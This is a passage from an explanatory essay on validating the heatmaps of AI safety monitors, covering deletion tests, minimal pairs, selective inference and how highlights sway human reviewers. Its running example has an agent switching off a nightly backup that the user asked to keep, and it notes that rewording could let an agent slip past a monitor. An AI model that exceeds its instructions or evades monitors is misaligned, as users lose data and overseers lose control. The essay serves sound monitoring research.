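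The random passages should be comparable to the flagged one. Seven tokens from the middle of a list of file names are a poor match for a clause in the agent's reply, because almost nothing later depends on those tokens.

The random-passage baseline is less informative for a pooling deletion because the heatmap's colours and the size of the fall come from the same weights and values. A passage with a large contribution will beat most random passages almost automatically. A text deletion reruns the language model, so the heatmap has a real chance of failing the test.

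### Necessary, sufficient or both

A passage is necessary for an alarm if deleting it drops the score below the threshold. It is sufficient if it keeps the score above the threshold by itself, which the engineer can test by pooling only the passage's activations, or by keeping its words and replacing everything else. In the example, the flagged clause is sufficient for the pooling step, where it scores 2.4 by itself, but it is not necessary.

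Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, express necessity and sufficiency as probabilities for single words. To estimate necessity, they replace a word, often along with some others, and count how often the verdict changes. To estimate sufficiency, they keep the word, replace others, and count how often the verdict stays the same. A hate-speech classifier should treat "women" in "I hate women" as fairly necessary, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient.

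A language model writes the replacement words, which keeps the text more natural than deletion does. The model was trained only on harmless text because otherwise it might complete a sentence about Muslims with something hateful. The classifier would then correctly flag the new words, making it look as if the word "Muslims" were enough to trigger the flag.

One of their classifiers had a sufficiency of 0.81 for "Muslims" and 0.29 for "women" in hateful sentences. It flagged 78% of neutral or supportive sentences about Muslims, but only 2% of those about women. A single importance score can fail to reflect such a difference. Two other classifiers gave "Muslims" almost the same score on SHAP, a standard importance measure (0.39 and 0.37), but the word's sufficiency was 0.82 in the first and 0.41 in the second. The first wrongly flagged 78% of the neutral or supportive sentences about Muslims,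 and the second 22%. The evidence covers only six classifiers and two groups of people, and the replacements became less natural as more words changed.

High sufficiency is therefore often a bad sign in a monitor. A good monitor shouldn't raise an alarm at the words about the backup when the user asked for that change.

### Same words, different intent

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the thing under test. Balkır and colleagues used a collection of test sentences that works this way, with "I hate" in one sentence and "I love" in another before the same group's name. Testing the backup monitor takes two versions of the user's request:

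- "Remove the duplicate files, and switch off the nightly backup."
- "Remove the duplicate files, but leave the nightly backup on."

The agent's reply is word for word the same after both requests, but it obeys the first and is misbehaviour after the second. Both requests mention the backup, so the presence of that word can't explain a difference in score. If the monitor scores the reply 1.7 after the first request and 1.9 after the second, it is responding to the phrase and hardly at all to the lack of permission. If it gives −0.5 and 1.9, its score depends on the request.

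The opposite kind of pair describes the same act in different words. For example, the agent might write that it "stopped the job that copies this folder every night". If the score drops from 1.9 to 0.2, an agent could avoid being flagged just by happening to use different words.

One minimal pair proves little, because any rewording changes more than the writer intended. An engineer should test a few dozen pairs on different tasks and count how often the harmful version scores higher and how often the harmless one still raises an alarm. These pairs show which difference the monitor responds to, but not at which tokens it detects that difference, so they complement the deletion tests.

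### Passages chosen because they scored high

Suppose an engineer checks whether a flagged passage differs from ordinary text, using a statistical test with a 5% false positive rate. If a harmless transcript has 100 independent passages, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A monitor that highlights unusual passages will tend to select those false positives. The test would be valid for a passage chosen in advance, but not for one flagged because it is unusual.

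Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, correct for this on pathology slides. They take a high-attention patch, find the most similar patches in a set of normal tissue, and use the most central of those as a reference. They then test whether the high-attention patch differs from the reference by more than random noise would explain.

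Selective inference compares the observed distance only with distances that would have led to the same selection. The researchers hold the rest of the data fixed and mathematically move the two patches closer together or further apart. At each distance, they check whether the first patch would still have had enough attention and whether the second would still have been the reference. Write D for the distance that noise alone would produce, d for the observed distance, and R for the set of distances that pass both checks:

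corrected p-value = P(D ≥ d and D is in R) / P(D is in R)

Suppose noise produces a distance of at least d 1% of the time and a distance in R 4% of the time, and that every distance of at least d is in R. Ignoring the selection gives a p-value of 0.01, which looks convincing, but correcting for it gives 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, which is weak evidence against noise.

In simulations, the corrected test kept its false-positive rate close to the intended 5%. The uncorrected test was too conservative in the ordinary simulations, because choosing a similar reference makes the distance smaller. Its false positives rose substantially only in a stress test that selected patches above the 99.99th percentile of normal attention and skipped the search for similar references.

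On slides from CAMELYON16, 3.7% of 297 high-attention patches from healthy slides differed significantly from their references under the corrected test, compared with 57.0% of 1,962 from slides with large metastases. For the patches from slides with large metastases, the figure was 46.8% with a cruder version of the test, which considers only the distances immediately around the observed one, and 11.7% with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value to allow for all the possible choices. These are not exact error and detection rates, because nobody knows which patches truly differ from their references, and a slide with cancer also has healthy patches that attract attention.

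The guarantee assumes Gaussian noise of a known size, but Hashimoto and colleagues had to estimate that size for the real slides. It is unclear what the noise would be for a token, because a language model computes essentially the same activation every time it reads the same text. The test also checks only whether a patch is unusual. In the blue-square experiment, the highlighted tumours would presumably have passed, although the classifier's output didn't depend on them.

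A simpler safeguard for monitors is to check whether the flagged passage stands out from the highest-scoring passages in several hundred harmless transcripts, one from each, rather than from average text. Deletions call for the same caution. If deleting a passage stops the alarm, that result is true of that transcript, but an engineer who tries 200 deletions should report all 200 results, not only the one with the largest effect.

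### Other attribution methods in long transcripts

An engineer who distrusts attention weights may instead trace the score back to the words with gradients or another attribution method, but these methods also have trouble with long texts. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in unrelated text and asked a language model for it. After checking that the answer was right, they used six existing methods to score how much each token had influenced the answer. Only the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the question should have influenced it.

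The six methods gave between 78% and 91% of their total score to irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens, and between 94% and 99% at 10,000 tokens. AT2, which learns from real deletions and did well in its own tests, was the best of the six at the longer length, but it put only 5.6% of its score on the relevant text in one model and 5.0% in another. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that adjusts the model's attention to each token to make the answer as likely as possible, with a penalty for raising attention on too many tokens. It put about 15% of its score on the relevant text.

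These figures understate how useful the scores are to someone who reads only the highest-scoring words. Suppose 72 of 10,000 tokens are relevant and score 8 each, while every other token scores 1. The relevant tokens all rank above the rest, yet they hold just 576 of 10,504 points, or 5.5%, because the small scores of the other 9,928 tokens add up.

Another of their experiments suggests that the rankings are useful but far from perfect. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. When AT2 supplied the scores, Qwen3-14B answered 82% of the questions correctly with 10% of the tokens removed, and 56% with 90% removed. When every token had the same score, it answered 4% correctly with 90% removed.

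The password test covers only simple retrieval. A linear probe's contributions are exact within the pooling step, so the problem arises only when someone traces activations back to words. For a 10,000-token transcript, deleting whole sentences and rerunning the language model is slower than computing a heatmap, but it measures each sentence's effect directly.

### What highlights do to the reader

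A passage that survives all these tests can still mislead the person who reads it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them how an image classifier labelled photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heatmaps, three saw other explanations, and one saw none. The heatmap groups were no better than the group without explanations at predicting when the classifier would be right or wrong. Explanations did help when they were based on concepts, such as stripes, or on what would have changed the classifier's answer. The heatmaps came from general saliency methods, not from learned attention weights as the title suggests, so the result is a warning about heatmaps in general.

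The clearest benefit of highlighting text is speed. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers decide whether research abstracts and product reviews met a criterion. In a demanding version of the task, mostly good highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, but did not improve accuracy. Bad highlights sometimes lowered accuracy. Workers whose highlights were all useless were often faster than workers who got a few good highlights among many bad ones, perhaps because they learned to ignore them all. A monitor's heatmaps probably also mix good and bad highlights, which would make them harder to learn to ignore.

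*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that, like a monitor's, support a conclusion. In its experiment, 63 students checked answers from language models, and some of the students saw the key facts highlighted.

| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

The highlights made students more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. *HoT* argues that this is still a net gain because models are usually right. For monitors of rare harms, highlights would instead lower overall accuracy, because most alarms are false. If 5% of alarms were correct and analysts behaved like these students, they would judge 56% of alarms correctly with highlights and 72% without. Accuracy varied widely between students, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but an analyst's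 tendency to accept highlighted alarms is most harmful where false alarms are most common.

The contrast was larger in a company's own review process, described by Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*. Reviewers checked AI-generated video ads for errors in how they showed a product. With an AI judge's findings on screen, reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One person reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without them. The findings may have helped reviewers notice real defects that people overlook, or reviewers may have copied the judge's mistakes. Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed, because they had no independent labels for those ads.

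Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong verdict. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When an AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

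A heatmap can also make people reject a correct verdict. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a scan that the model correctly called malignant. Seven of eight doctors thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong area, and seven of eight kept their benign diagnosis. The researchers picked out this single case, and the doctors might have disagreed with the model anyway. But an analyst could similarly dismiss a real alarm because the highlighted token, such as "Done!", looks irrelevant.

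Other studies found weaker effects. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) marked likely errors for its annotators and found no sign that they learned to accept the marks blindly. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators similar marks. No kind of highlight made them consistently faster, not even highlights based on what other professionals had corrected, so accurate marks don't guarantee a useful display.

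None of these people were reviewing flagged AI conversations, so a company should run its own trial. It could hide the highlights in a random share of cases, compare analysts' decisions with and without them on conversations where the right answer is known, and count missed harms separately from wrongly confirmed alarms. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people corrected fewer AI-suggested labels when they had to supply the right one themselves, so an analyst should be able to reject a highlight without marking a better passage. Analysts also need to know that text without a highlight has not been cleared. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of highlighted fallacies, worried that readers would assume it had.

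### How much proof each use needs

Ranking cases for review requires the least testing. A monitor can rank conversations sensibly even if its heatmap is worthless, so the company mainly needs evidence that the scores are accurate. Reviewers have little time to test the heatmap themselves. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day, which is 36 to 48 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift. Software could run the text deletions before a case reaches reviewers and leave out the heatmap if deleting the flagged passage changes the score no more than deleting random passages does.

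Stopping a response also depends on the score, but here a mistake leaves a user without an answer. The engineer needs the false-alarm rate on real traffic and on minimal pairs with alarming words and harmless intent. If the system removes only the flagged passage and lets the rest through, a check independent of the monitor must confirm that the rest is safe. Deleting the agent's sentence about the backup would bring the score below zero but leave the backup off.

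For debugging, the highlight has to be faithful, but it doesn't have to mark harm. A red "Done!" is a useful lead if both deletions confirm that it raises the score. The engineer should then test the suspected shortcut on many transcripts by adding exclamation marks to harmless replies and removing them from harmful ones. A randomization test is a quick first check of whether the colours depend on training at all.

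Tests of the monitor describe only the monitor, so they can't supply the evidence needed to accuse a user or a model. Before a company bans a user for seeking a nerve agent, a reviewer who hasn't seen the highlighting should find the same problem in the full conversation and consider whether a toxicologist might have written it. A claim that a model deceived its user needs evidence about the model and what it did, which in the backup case is the user's request, the agent's reply and the log entry for the command. The request and the log entry would prove that the agent exceeded its instructions even if the monitor had highlighted only "Done!". But the agent openly admits the change in its reply, so a charge of deception would fail however strongly the monitor highlighted the sentence.
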